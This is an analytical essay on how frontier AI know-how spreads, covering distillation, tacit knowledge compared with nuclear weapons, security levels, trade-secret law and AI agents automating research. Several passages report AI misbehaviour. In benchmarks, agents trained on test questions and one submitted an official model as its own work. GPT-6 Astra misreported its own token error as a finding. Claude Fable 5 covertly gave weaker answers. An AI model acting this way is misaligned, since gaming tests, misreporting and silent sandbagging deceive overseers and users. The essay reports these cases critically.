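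Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, had taken a position between these views in April. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation and that it clearly helped, but she thought several other factors were "at least as important". She said that Chinese scientists and engineers are genuinely innovative, and that a policy that assumed their progress came only from theft would be a mistake.

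Some of the other factors Toner listed are illegitimate. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. Two weeks before the hearing, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies. Toner also described distillation as a way for followers to speed up or skip parts of the training process, though they still need the rest of it.

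Toner acknowledged that public information doesn't show how large the effect is, so her ranking of the factors is a judgement. The agencies may know more than they have published, but on the public evidence Toner's view is more convincing than theirs, because a company that developed its models mainly by distillation could not have pretrained Kimi K3.

### From a few followers to many

Moonshot and DeepSeek are well-funded companies with experienced staff. Whether smaller groups will eventually acquire the same capabilities depends on how fast the cost falls. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models each actor as comparing what a capability is worth to it with what it would cost to acquire. Better hardware, better algorithms and the spread of knowledge lower the cost every year, so more actors find the capability worth buying or building. Governments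 that want to keep a dangerous capability from untrustworthy groups then have more groups to watch, and the work may eventually exceed what they can sustain, so controls can weaken even if nobody changes them.

A simple example shows why controls on chips or cloud services buy time instead of stopping the spread. Suppose a capability costs $100 million and a control triples that to $300 million. An actor willing to pay a billion will still buy it, and one willing to pay $10 million could not have afforded it anyway. The control stops only those in between, and only for a while. If the cost falls by a factor *f* each year and the control multiplies it by *k*, the delay is

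log *k* / log *f* years.

If export controls triple compute costs, as Aschenbrenner estimated, they delay followers by about 11 months if costs fall by a factor of 3.2 each year, or just under six months if costs fall by a factor of ten.

Sytsma recommends using this time to build defences and to control other things an attacker would need, such as weapon materials, because these may stay scarce after the models become common. He also favours forms of enforcement whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows.

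The model includes know-how in the cost, which is reasonable when many people have the skill but less so when experts are scarce. Meta could afford almost any salary in 2024 and still produced a disappointing Llama 4, so an actor willing to pay the full cost of building one of the newest models may still fail. Cost better describes the barrier to building older models, whose recipes are public.

### From lags to head counts

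A lag measures only how quickly the fastest follower catches up. It would be 93 days whether Moonshot were the only company able to keep up or fifty others were just behind. Estimating how many people hold the know-how therefore also requires the number of followers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes three leading companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Few of those dozens are likely to be as close to the frontier as Moonshot. But if only 12 of them had core teams of 30, that would be 360 people, more than twice the 150 whom Luan would trust with a giant compute budget.

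Short lags are evidence against the smallest estimates. Someone at Moonshot had to lead the pretraining of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and they could not have learned how to rescue a failing run from any amount of text generated by Claude. At least a few teams outside the leading American companies must therefore include people with that skill.

It is much less clear that those teams could have gone first. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish between the AI capabilities China gets from its own chips, talent and data and those it gets from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, returning staff, espionage and the use of American models as tools. Rather than count months, they ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A follower that depended on the leaders' outputs would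 soon slow down too, while one with good methods and enough chips of its own would catch up and might move ahead. As long as the leaders keep releasing better models, both kinds of follower can have the same three-month lag.

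## Whether the know-how can be kept secret

Governments have tried for eighty years to stop the know-how for nuclear weapons from spreading, using stronger tools than any AI company has, including security clearances, prison sentences and control over the materials. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), so secrecy has not stopped the spread, though it may well have slowed it. This history is useful because researchers have studied in detail who knew what and how long copying took.

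### Tacit knowledge and the bomb

In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons could be lost, and that the common belief that they cannot be uninvented is largely wrong. Physics textbooks will survive, they argued, but designing and building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge. If the people who have it died without training successors, later designers would have to go through something like the original invention again. In the longer study reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, they suggest that a break of two generations might be enough. They compare this with making stone tools, a skill some archaeologists believe they have recovered, though nobody can be sure that they work the way Stone Age toolmakers did.

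Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In May 1942 its future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from work the planners had expected to do elsewhere, but much of it came from engineering tasks that had looked simple to them. Some of the world's best physicists badly underestimated how many people their own project needed, which is a reason to be cautious about quick estimates such as Jensen Huang's that 150 researchers could create a new OpenAI.

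MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. By then the laboratories had put much of their knowledge into computer programs of up to a million lines, but the designers insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers left. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, puts the number at only about 50 at the height of the Cold War, and says it takes roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a designer. Like the smallest counts of AI experts, these figures cover only the people whose judgement guides the design, and leave out the machinists, assemblers and others needed to build the weapons.

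The attempts to copy the American bomb are harder to interpret. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. Stalin gave the project top priority, but Soviet scientists still took four years to copy the design, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. They also had to build an industry to produce the fissile material, however, so not all of that time went into acquiring tacit knowledge. Britain's attempt also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on that project, and the resulting bomb differed significantly from the American one.

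Dennis adds a case from inside the United States, where the government founded a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its first two tests failed, even though its designers were capable, had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, and worked in the same country as the experts who had written it. They were trying to make something different from the Los Alamos weapons, so a team repeating an old design might have done better.

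MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against overstating their conclusion. Anyone starting now knows from earlier programmes roughly how hard the task is, and some of the skills would survive in civilian nuclear power and ordinary military industry. MacKenzie and Spinardi also cannot rule out simpler routes to a crude weapon. Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will not necessarily stop. He calls the lack of it a "show slower". Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a system that also includes materials, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons. On this view, a country that let its designers' skills fade but kept everything else would have made little progress towards uninventing the bomb.

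### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory hired David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently completed doctorates in physics, to test whether newcomers could design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory had expected the project to last a year, but it lasted three and took about three person-years of work, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that obtains and publishes declassified American documents.

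A State Department announcement at the time called the design workable. Decades later, Dobson recalled that a senior Livermore designer had told the physicists their weapon "would have made a pretty impressive bang". Nautilus draws the usual lesson, that the obstacle for a new nuclear state is getting the material, not the know-how.

Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, disputes this in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, because government censors have removed almost everything that would show whether the design was any good. In the surviving fragments of a critique, two Livermore scientists write that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with the newcomers' figures, and that the newcomers' confidence in their prediction seemed unwarranted. Dobson's recollection is second-hand and vague. Wellerstein claims only that no public evidence shows the weapon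 would have worked, not that it would have failed.

A good design would have been only a start, since the project's own cost estimate assumed several hundred employees just to produce the material. The three physicists ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and the laboratory had chosen them for their ability to do independent research. When someone at a later briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the report, suggested not. Frank also thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a weapon, but that knowledge and understanding were much harder to pass on.

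The experiment therefore conflicts with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument less than it first seems to. Three able people used published knowledge to produce a design on paper, but nobody asked them to build it, and they would have needed most of the tacit knowledge at that stage.

The organisers took the informal spread of knowledge seriously enough to let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's raised eyebrow or look of surprise might have revealed which ideas were right. No precaution could take away what Dobson described as the physicists' big advantage over the wartime scientists, which was that "we knew it could work".

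### How far the comparison with AI goes

News of success helps followers in AI too, as the quick copies of OpenAI's o1 showed. In both fields, documents are incomplete, and a small group makes the decisions that a much larger staff depends on.

But AI engineers can practise far more easily than nuclear weapons designers. A nuclear test is rare, expensive and hard to hide, whereas an engineer can train a small model privately and see from the loss whether a change helped. Since people acquire tacit knowledge by practice, it should spread faster in AI. Consistent with this, Dennis gives ten years for training a weapons designer, while Luan reported three or four years for some of the best people in AI. The largest training runs are closer to the nuclear case, because few people ever get to take part in one.

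AI developers can also turn more of their skill into tools. Dennis describes how this happened with the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later built that skill into machines, so users now need to learn only how to operate them. AI developers have likewise built training skills into software, which is partly why OpenAI staff thought five to ten of them could retrain GPT-4. Software libraries now often handle work that required tacit knowledge in 2022, although new work of this kind keeps appearing at the frontier.

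Control of materials is weaker in AI than in nuclear weapons. The material for a nuclear bomb has few legitimate buyers, but companies worldwide buy or rent AI chips for ordinary business. Unlike nuclear states, AI companies also sell the public access to what they build, so rivals can study the models and train on their answers.

In one respect, AI secrets are easier to keep than nuclear ones, because they don't have to last as long. A bomb built to a 1945 design would be as destructive now as it was then, so a government has to guard the details indefinitely. An AI company trying to stay ahead needs to guard a training recipe only until it has a better one. This doesn't help a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability rare, because the capability becomes cheaper to reach every year and old recipes will eventually be enough.

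### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that AI companies could protect their most important methods if they tried. He estimated that only dozens of people needed the details of any one breakthrough, even if more had to know the basic idea. A company could vet those people, separate their work from everyone else's and monitor them closely. He thought AI companies' security was hardly better than an ordinary start-up's, because they did little to check employees' backgrounds or limit what staff could see.

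Some ideas are hard to keep secret because they are short enough to pass on in a conversation. Aschenbrenner responds with the example of quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to buy and sell. Several people told him that they could wipe out their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. Yet such firms keep their secrets and their advantage, so ideas that are easy to explain may still be kept secret.

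The example shows that well-paid people who know valuable ideas can keep them secret, but it is less clear that AI companies could achieve the same secrecy. Trading firms whose secrets leaked may have closed, leaving only the successful ones as examples. A trading firm also doesn't have to sell its model to the public or announce what the model can do. Many trading firms make departing staff wait months before joining a competitor, which AI companies in California generally cannot do.

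In the best-known case since then, Aschenbrenner's distinction between the idea and its details also mattered less than he hoped. Competitors saw what OpenAI's o1 could do and worked out enough of the details themselves. OpenAI could have kept its advantage longer by keeping the model private, but then it could not have sold access to it.

Aschenbrenner conceded that strict security slows research but argued that it was worth it. If it slowed a company by 10 per cent, his illustrative figure, the company would lose about five weeks of progress a year. A company three months ahead of a rival with lax security would lose its whole lead in about two and a half years, so no company wants to act alone. If all the American companies accepted the same slowdown, none would lose ground to the others. He thought that progress at 90 per cent of full speed that stayed in the United States was far better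 than progress at full speed that leaked immediately.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much of the followers' know-how comes from leaks. If Chinese developers learn mainly from stolen or overheard secrets, five weeks a year is a small loss. If they learn mainly from their own experiments, published work and the leaders' products, American companies would lose the five weeks and gain little. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) takes the second view of AI leads in general, arguing that they cannot last because software capabilities spread so quickly. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap closed because nobody guarded the secrets. The size of the gap doesn't show which explanation is right, since it would be the same under both.

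Aschenbrenner did not think companies alone could stop a determined state from stealing their secrets. He wanted the government to help them do that, with researchers working in secure rooms under extreme vetting and constant monitoring. But he thought China had not yet made AI secrets a top target, so for the time being companies only had to improve their security faster than the spying intensified.

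### Security levels and their cost to research

The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, July 2026) describes in detail what such protection would involve. Twenty experts, ten at a meeting in May 2025 and ten in writing, rated how feasible various kinds of attack would be for attackers with different resources, and how well various defences would work. The researchers grouped the defences into five levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker. They leave companies to decide which level to use for each insight.

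| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Some of the added measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic protection of computers and networks | Minimal |
| 2 | A lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers, informal limits on who sees sensitive work | Minimal |
| 3 | A ten-person criminal group with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal divisions between projects, screening of new staff, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
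| 4 | A state operation with 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million | Isolated networks, strict travel rules, remote work only from approved places | Reshapes how the organisation works |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion | Government-style clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site | Severe, with security put ahead of convenience and even of keeping systems running |

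Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 kinds of attack in nine categories, including software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, physical break-ins and the recruitment of staff. The experts worried most about people. Employees may accidentally give away sensitive information in casual talk or conference presentations, and no technical control can fully prevent that. Even the weakest attackers could carry out several kinds of attack, mostly because these exploit ordinary carelessness.

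The report's central principle is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that each person can access only the part they need. At level 2, staff habitually avoid sharing sensitive research across the whole company. At level 3, the company defines separate compartments, lists who may enter each one and monitors what passes between them. Level 4 adds encryption between compartments, so that even a spy on the staff could reach only one area of research. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

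This fits badly with Lambert's finding that the best core teams share results quickly. Compartments might have hindered the hunt for the torch.sum bug during the GPT-4.5 run, for example. If each of the seemingly unrelated faults had belonged to a different compartment, perhaps nobody would have been able to compare them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, and advise companies to organise the work so that as few people as possible have to do so.

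They don't estimate how much each level would slow research. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, but disagreed about whether the upper levels were worth the disruption. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was costly and that it was necessary against the strongest attackers. Intelligence specialists tended to think advanced physical protection was essential, while some specialists in ordinary computer security doubted that it was worth the money. Only one of the 20 participants was listed as an expert in AI research, so the group was better qualified to judge the defences than their effect on a training project.

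A company also can't move to the top levels at short notice, because secure buildings, clearances and separate supply chains can take years to arrange, and some may need government support. By the time a company knows that it has a secret worth protecting at level 5, it may be too late to start. Even for level 5, one could plausibly claim only that it would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

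The authors consider insights harder to protect than model weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its staff need to use the insights every day in code, documents and conversations. Internal AI tools add to the risk, because a coding assistant with access to everything may show employees material they are not supposed to see.

### What the law protects

Companies can also go to court to protect their know-how. American law treats information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Proper means include independent discovery and reverse engineering, so a developer can legally work out a rival's data mixture through its own tests. Copying the mixture from a stolen file would probably break trade-secret law. Because owners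 must take reasonable measures, companies also have a legal reason to adopt at least the lower security levels.

The clearest success so far is the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026. Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents while working at Google, according to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that, after an 11-day trial, a jury found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department called it the first successful prosecution related to AI theft by China.

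A prosecutor can show a jury two thousand pages of stolen files. An engineer who memorised three sentences and repeated them over dinner would leave almost no evidence, though the sentences might be worth more. The case also shows how slowly the law works compared with the field. Ding copied the files in 2022 and 2023, and the verdict came at least two years later. With efficiency improving 3.2 times a year, a training recipe stolen at the same time would by then have needed about ten times as much compute as the current one. Such a conviction may deter later thefts, but it can't reverse a transfer that has already happened.

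The law does even less to protect knowledge that people carry in their heads. Employees may generally take their skills and experience to a new job. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal court can order a former employee not to use a particular secret, but it cannot forbid them to take a job simply because of what they know. It can place conditions on the new job only if there is evidence that the employee threatens to misuse a secret. A company could perhaps stop a former engineer from using its exact optimizer settings, but it could not stop them from being suspicious of rare crashes.

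A non-compete agreement avoids this problem by keeping the person away from competitors, so nobody has to prove what that person remembers. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, voids almost all of these agreements. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the rule before it took effect, and other states still allow them to varying degrees. English courts enforce reasonable ones. A wait of six to 12 months, like the one Google DeepMind reportedly imposes on some researchers, makes what they remember less valuable but hardly affects their judgement.

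Recent suits between companies have the same limits. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The following month it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company was hiring xAI's staff to obtain its trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. Apple's later suit concerns what OpenAI allegedly learned from prospective hires, which is closer to personal knowledge than copied files are. Hiring a competitor's staff is lawful in itself, so the former employer has to show that specific secrets went with them. A copied file is much stronger evidence of that than an improvement in the new employer's models, which could have many causes.

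American courts also have little power over a developer in another country. They can punish an engineer who is still in California when investigators discover the theft, as Ding was, but they can't easily make a company abroad stop using a method it has already learned.

### How the number of holders changes what secrecy can achieve

A simple model shows why both the number of people who know a secret and the number who could discover it matter. Suppose each of *n* people who know it has a chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, through carelessness, a job change or spying. Suppose also that rivals discover it independently at an average rate of *λ* times a year. If the two risks are independent and steady, they add up, and the secret lasts on average

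1/(*np* + *λ*) years.

The table assumes that *p* is one in a thousand. That value is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on it.

| People who know the secret | Average life if no rival could discover it | Average life if rivals would discover it in about a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33 years | Almost 12 months |
| 150 | Almost 7 years | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 6 months |
| 3,000 | 4 months | 3 months |

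If nobody else could discover the secret, Aschenbrenner's proposal to reduce the number of holders from thousands to dozens would extend the secret's average life from a few months to decades. If rivals would discover it within about a year anyway, the same reduction would gain only about nine months. That could still be useful, since the best open models were only about three months behind the leaders in December 2026, but security can't keep the secret for longer than rivals need to discover it themselves.

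How long a secret lasts depends on how many capable people work elsewhere. Suppose a competent team would take ten years on average to find a particular idea. With ten such teams working separately, the first would find it in about a year, and with fifty, in about ten weeks. With fifty teams, reducing the number of insiders from 3,000 to 30 would keep the idea secret only about a month longer. Secrecy could therefore preserve a long lead if only a few dozen people in the world can invent frontier methods and most of them work for two or three companies, but it can preserve only a short lead if there are thousands of such people, spread over many employers and countries.

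The model understates the risk to companies in one respect, because it treats leaks as independent when they are not. The hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 could read what many people had written, however careful each of them was. Dividing knowledge into compartments helps most against leaks of this kind. It can't split an idea that fits in one sentence, but it can stop one spy or stolen account from revealing every such idea. It also works well for a long pipeline, where an outsider needs all the parts. The weak point is the small group of people who have to fit the parts together and so know nearly everything.

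Tacit knowledge needs a different kind of protection, because a company loses it when the people who have it leave. Most spying can't obtain it, since a rival can't copy it from a server or pick it up from an overheard remark. Dennis notes that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach skills it lacked, despite American programmes meant to prevent this. An AI company therefore has to persuade the people with this knowledge to stay. That is easier with 14 of them, the core team implied by Luan's estimate of the world total, because the company can offer each one a fortune and will notice at once if one is thinking of leaving. If it has several hundred, some will leave every year whatever it pays, and their new employers will gradually learn to do the same work.

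## What changes when AI systems do the research work

When an engineer leaves, a company can keep the engineer's skill if an AI model can do the same job. In 2026, Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code, and AI agents (models that work through a task with software tools) could post-train a small model without human help. People with access to such agents no longer have to learn some of the know-how that earlier teams needed.

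### How know-how gets into a model

Models learn well-documented methods from the papers, tutorials and public code in their pretraining text. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents find supervised fine-tuning easy because the internet has many examples of it. Fixes that engineers never wrote up are missing from the pretraining text.

Inside a company, an agent can also read private code, staff messages and records of old experiments. If a setting has an odd value, the agent can search for the discussion in which somebody chose it, while a new engineer would have to ask a colleague. The company can give the agent access to these files without training the model on them, so it can sell the model to everyone and still keep this part of the know-how to itself.

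Models can also learn from practice. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates post-training exercises for agents to carry out. Developers can record each agent's steps and train a model on the records, which puts the skill in the model's weights. Other projects put the know-how into the software around the model. AutoTrainess, for example, gives the agent explicit procedures for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation.

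People acquire tacit knowledge in much the same way, but their experience can't be copied as a model's weights can. If a model can train other models, its weights are more valuable to a thief because they contain some of the know-how. A developer that publishes such weights makes that know-how available to everyone.

### How much of the work AI does at Anthropic

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its use of AI in research. In mid-2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put Claude's share of the company's code at 80 per cent, while an article in The Decoder put it at over 90 per cent. In its August risk report, Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

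Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also built an index of how much of its research and development Claude leads. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. The company compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, then sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each kind on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). At level 4, the AI does most of the task from high-level instructions and a person supervises.

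In August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous. Work that leaves little written trace, such as a conversation to decide which model to train next, may be missing from the sample. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

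Research has sped up less than these shares might suggest. In its August risk report, Anthropic also said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, Benzinga reported. A standard formula shows how the gain can stay below a factor of two even when AI does so much of the work. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes

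1/(1 − *a* + *a*/*k*)

times as fast. If 26 per cent of the work took no time at all, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. If 90 per cent went twice as fast, the figure would be 1.8. The work that AI does not speed up, including waiting for chips to finish an experiment, soon limits the gain.

Anthropic has also compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. If a match means only agreement with the human, the test doesn't measure whether Claude's other choices were better or worse.

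Outsiders have had trouble checking all this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could learn something valuable from how it uses AI in research, so companies have a new kind of know-how to guard.

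### Agents that post-train other models

The PostTrainBench study gives a better view of what commercially available models can do without a company's private resources. In each run, an agent had ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, with internet access, to prepare a small base model for one of seven tests. Rank and colleagues supplied no training data, starter code or settings. Each agent attempted all 28 combinations of the seven tests and four base models, which had about 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, roughly tripled the base models' average score, but its models scored less than half as high on average as the developers' own post-trained versions.

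| Test | Base models | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School arithmetic | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Short programs | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
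| Weighted average | 7.5% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The average gives more weight to tests where official post-training adds fewer points. For instance, a point on the graduate-level science test counts about three times as much as a point on the function-calling test.

Much of the improvement came from getting models to answer in the right format. Base models often fail because they use the wrong one, and showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average to 18.1 per cent. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 per cent fairly easily by teaching format and instruction-following. Going further would probably take distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods.

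Agents beat the official versions in a few cases. One agent raised the score of Google's Gemma-3-4B on a function-calling test to 89 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the official version. But the agent had only that test to prepare for, while Google was building a general assistant.

The agents used a narrow range of methods, and all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and the best agent did so in 3 per cent of tasks. The agents spent most of their effort revising the data and settings.

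But the agents could recover from ordinary failures. Claude Opus 4.5, while training Gemma to write short programs, started a job on about 203,000 examples that was only 38 per cent complete after almost six hours. When the job timed out, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a run. It then fixed a missing file and trained again on 30,000 examples, raising the score from zero to 37 per cent. An experienced engineer would probably have estimated the training time first, but many newcomers learn to do that by making the same mistake.

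Agents also cheated. A model acting as judge flagged 23 cases in which agents had trained on test questions or close copies, 12 of them in Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs. In another case, Kimi K2.5 failed to train a usable model and submitted the official version instead. The researchers gave flagged runs the base model's score but acknowledge that the judge can miss cases. A company that wants to automate this work therefore needs somebody who knows enough to check the results.

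Scores rose quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9 per cent, and Opus 4.6 more than doubled that about six months later. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for one of the four base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, the model scored 36.5 per cent, compared with 4.5 for the base model and 44.8 for Alibaba's version. The agent therefore closed about 79 per cent of the gap, whereas Opus 4.6 had closed 36 per cent across all four models. These figures aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is too large for the choice of base model alone to explain.

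In July 2026, Rank told The Information that he expected AI to match human researchers at post-training by December. AI looks close to doing so on this benchmark, but training a small model for one test is much simpler than carrying out Amazon's eight-step process or keeping a run going on 100,000 chips.

### Where the models fall short

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested a different part of research. The researchers gave models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including planning research projects, designing graphics and analysing data, and graded the results by the standard they apply to staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the test covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 per cent of the required points. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or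 revised every piece of work.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A similar mistake in a test of a new architecture could lead a lab to use a large training run on the wrong design.

The next round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference is a reason for caution about Anthropic's index, because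 Claude did the rating, although the index measures who does the work rather than how well they do it.

Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't train frontier models, so a company whose agents can read years of its own experiments might get better results than Epoch did. AI can also already do some tasks well enough to be useful. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

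### If widely sold models spread the skill

A group that wants to build a model can now buy some of the expertise it lacks. Testers writing for Latent Space, an AI engineering publication, found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sells to the public, could help choose and train models, label data and read logs. Such help can be cheap. Based on figures in the PostTrainBench paper, using Opus 4.6 to post-train each of four models for each of seven tests cost at most about $1,600 in total, including the chips.

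AI agents that do research work should make the minimum team smaller. The team in the earlier example has one leader, four systems specialists and three data specialists. If agents let one systems specialist do the work of four and one data specialist do the work of three, the team shrinks from eight people to three. But if only six people in the world can lead a run, there can still be at most six teams. Agents would increase the number of teams only if they could also do the leader's job or train more people to do it. The limit in the example would then rise to 30 teams, because there are 40 systems specialists and 30 data specialists, and each team needs one of each.

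The evidence so far suggests that AI agents can replace specialists before they can replace leaders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a target of September 2026 for an AI with the skill of a research intern and March 2028 for one with the skill of a full researcher, The Information reports. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki said OpenAI had reached the intern level, according to Latent Space. An AI at that level can take over many tasks in a training project but can't direct it.

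If followers can buy the same AI help as leaders, their lag should stay about the same or shrink. Suppose a leader gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index and a follower is three months, or 3.5 points, behind. If AI makes both 50 per cent faster, a 3.5-point gap will soon equal only two months. The number of groups close behind the leaders would change more than the lag.

### If the best know-how stays in private models

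A leading company can instead use its best model for its own research before anyone else gets it, and can limit what buyers do with the version it sells. Anthropic set such limits on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as how to build the infrastructure for training large models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Its stated reason, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, was concern about speeding up AI development as a whole.

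After an outcry, Anthropic made the limits visible. Fable 5 now openly passes such requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its top model for frontier research while denying that use to others. He said this would increase the imbalance of power.

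Such limits work only if buyers can't get similar help elsewhere. In the *TrainExplorer* results, Opus 4.8 scored 30.8 per cent as an agent and Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, scored 30.3. Kimi K3's results were uneven, and it scored zero on calling functions, but no company can now cut off access to agents of this quality. Companies still control their best unreleased models and the private code and records those models can search.

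In this case the minimum team would also shrink, but mainly inside the companies with the best models. A few senior researchers there could each direct hundreds of agents, while an outside group would still need most of the specialists it needs now. Money would also matter more. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told a conference that researchers would soon spend as much on the company's Codex coding agent as OpenAI spends on hiring them. A small team with the same access but a tenth of the budget could afford far fewer agents.

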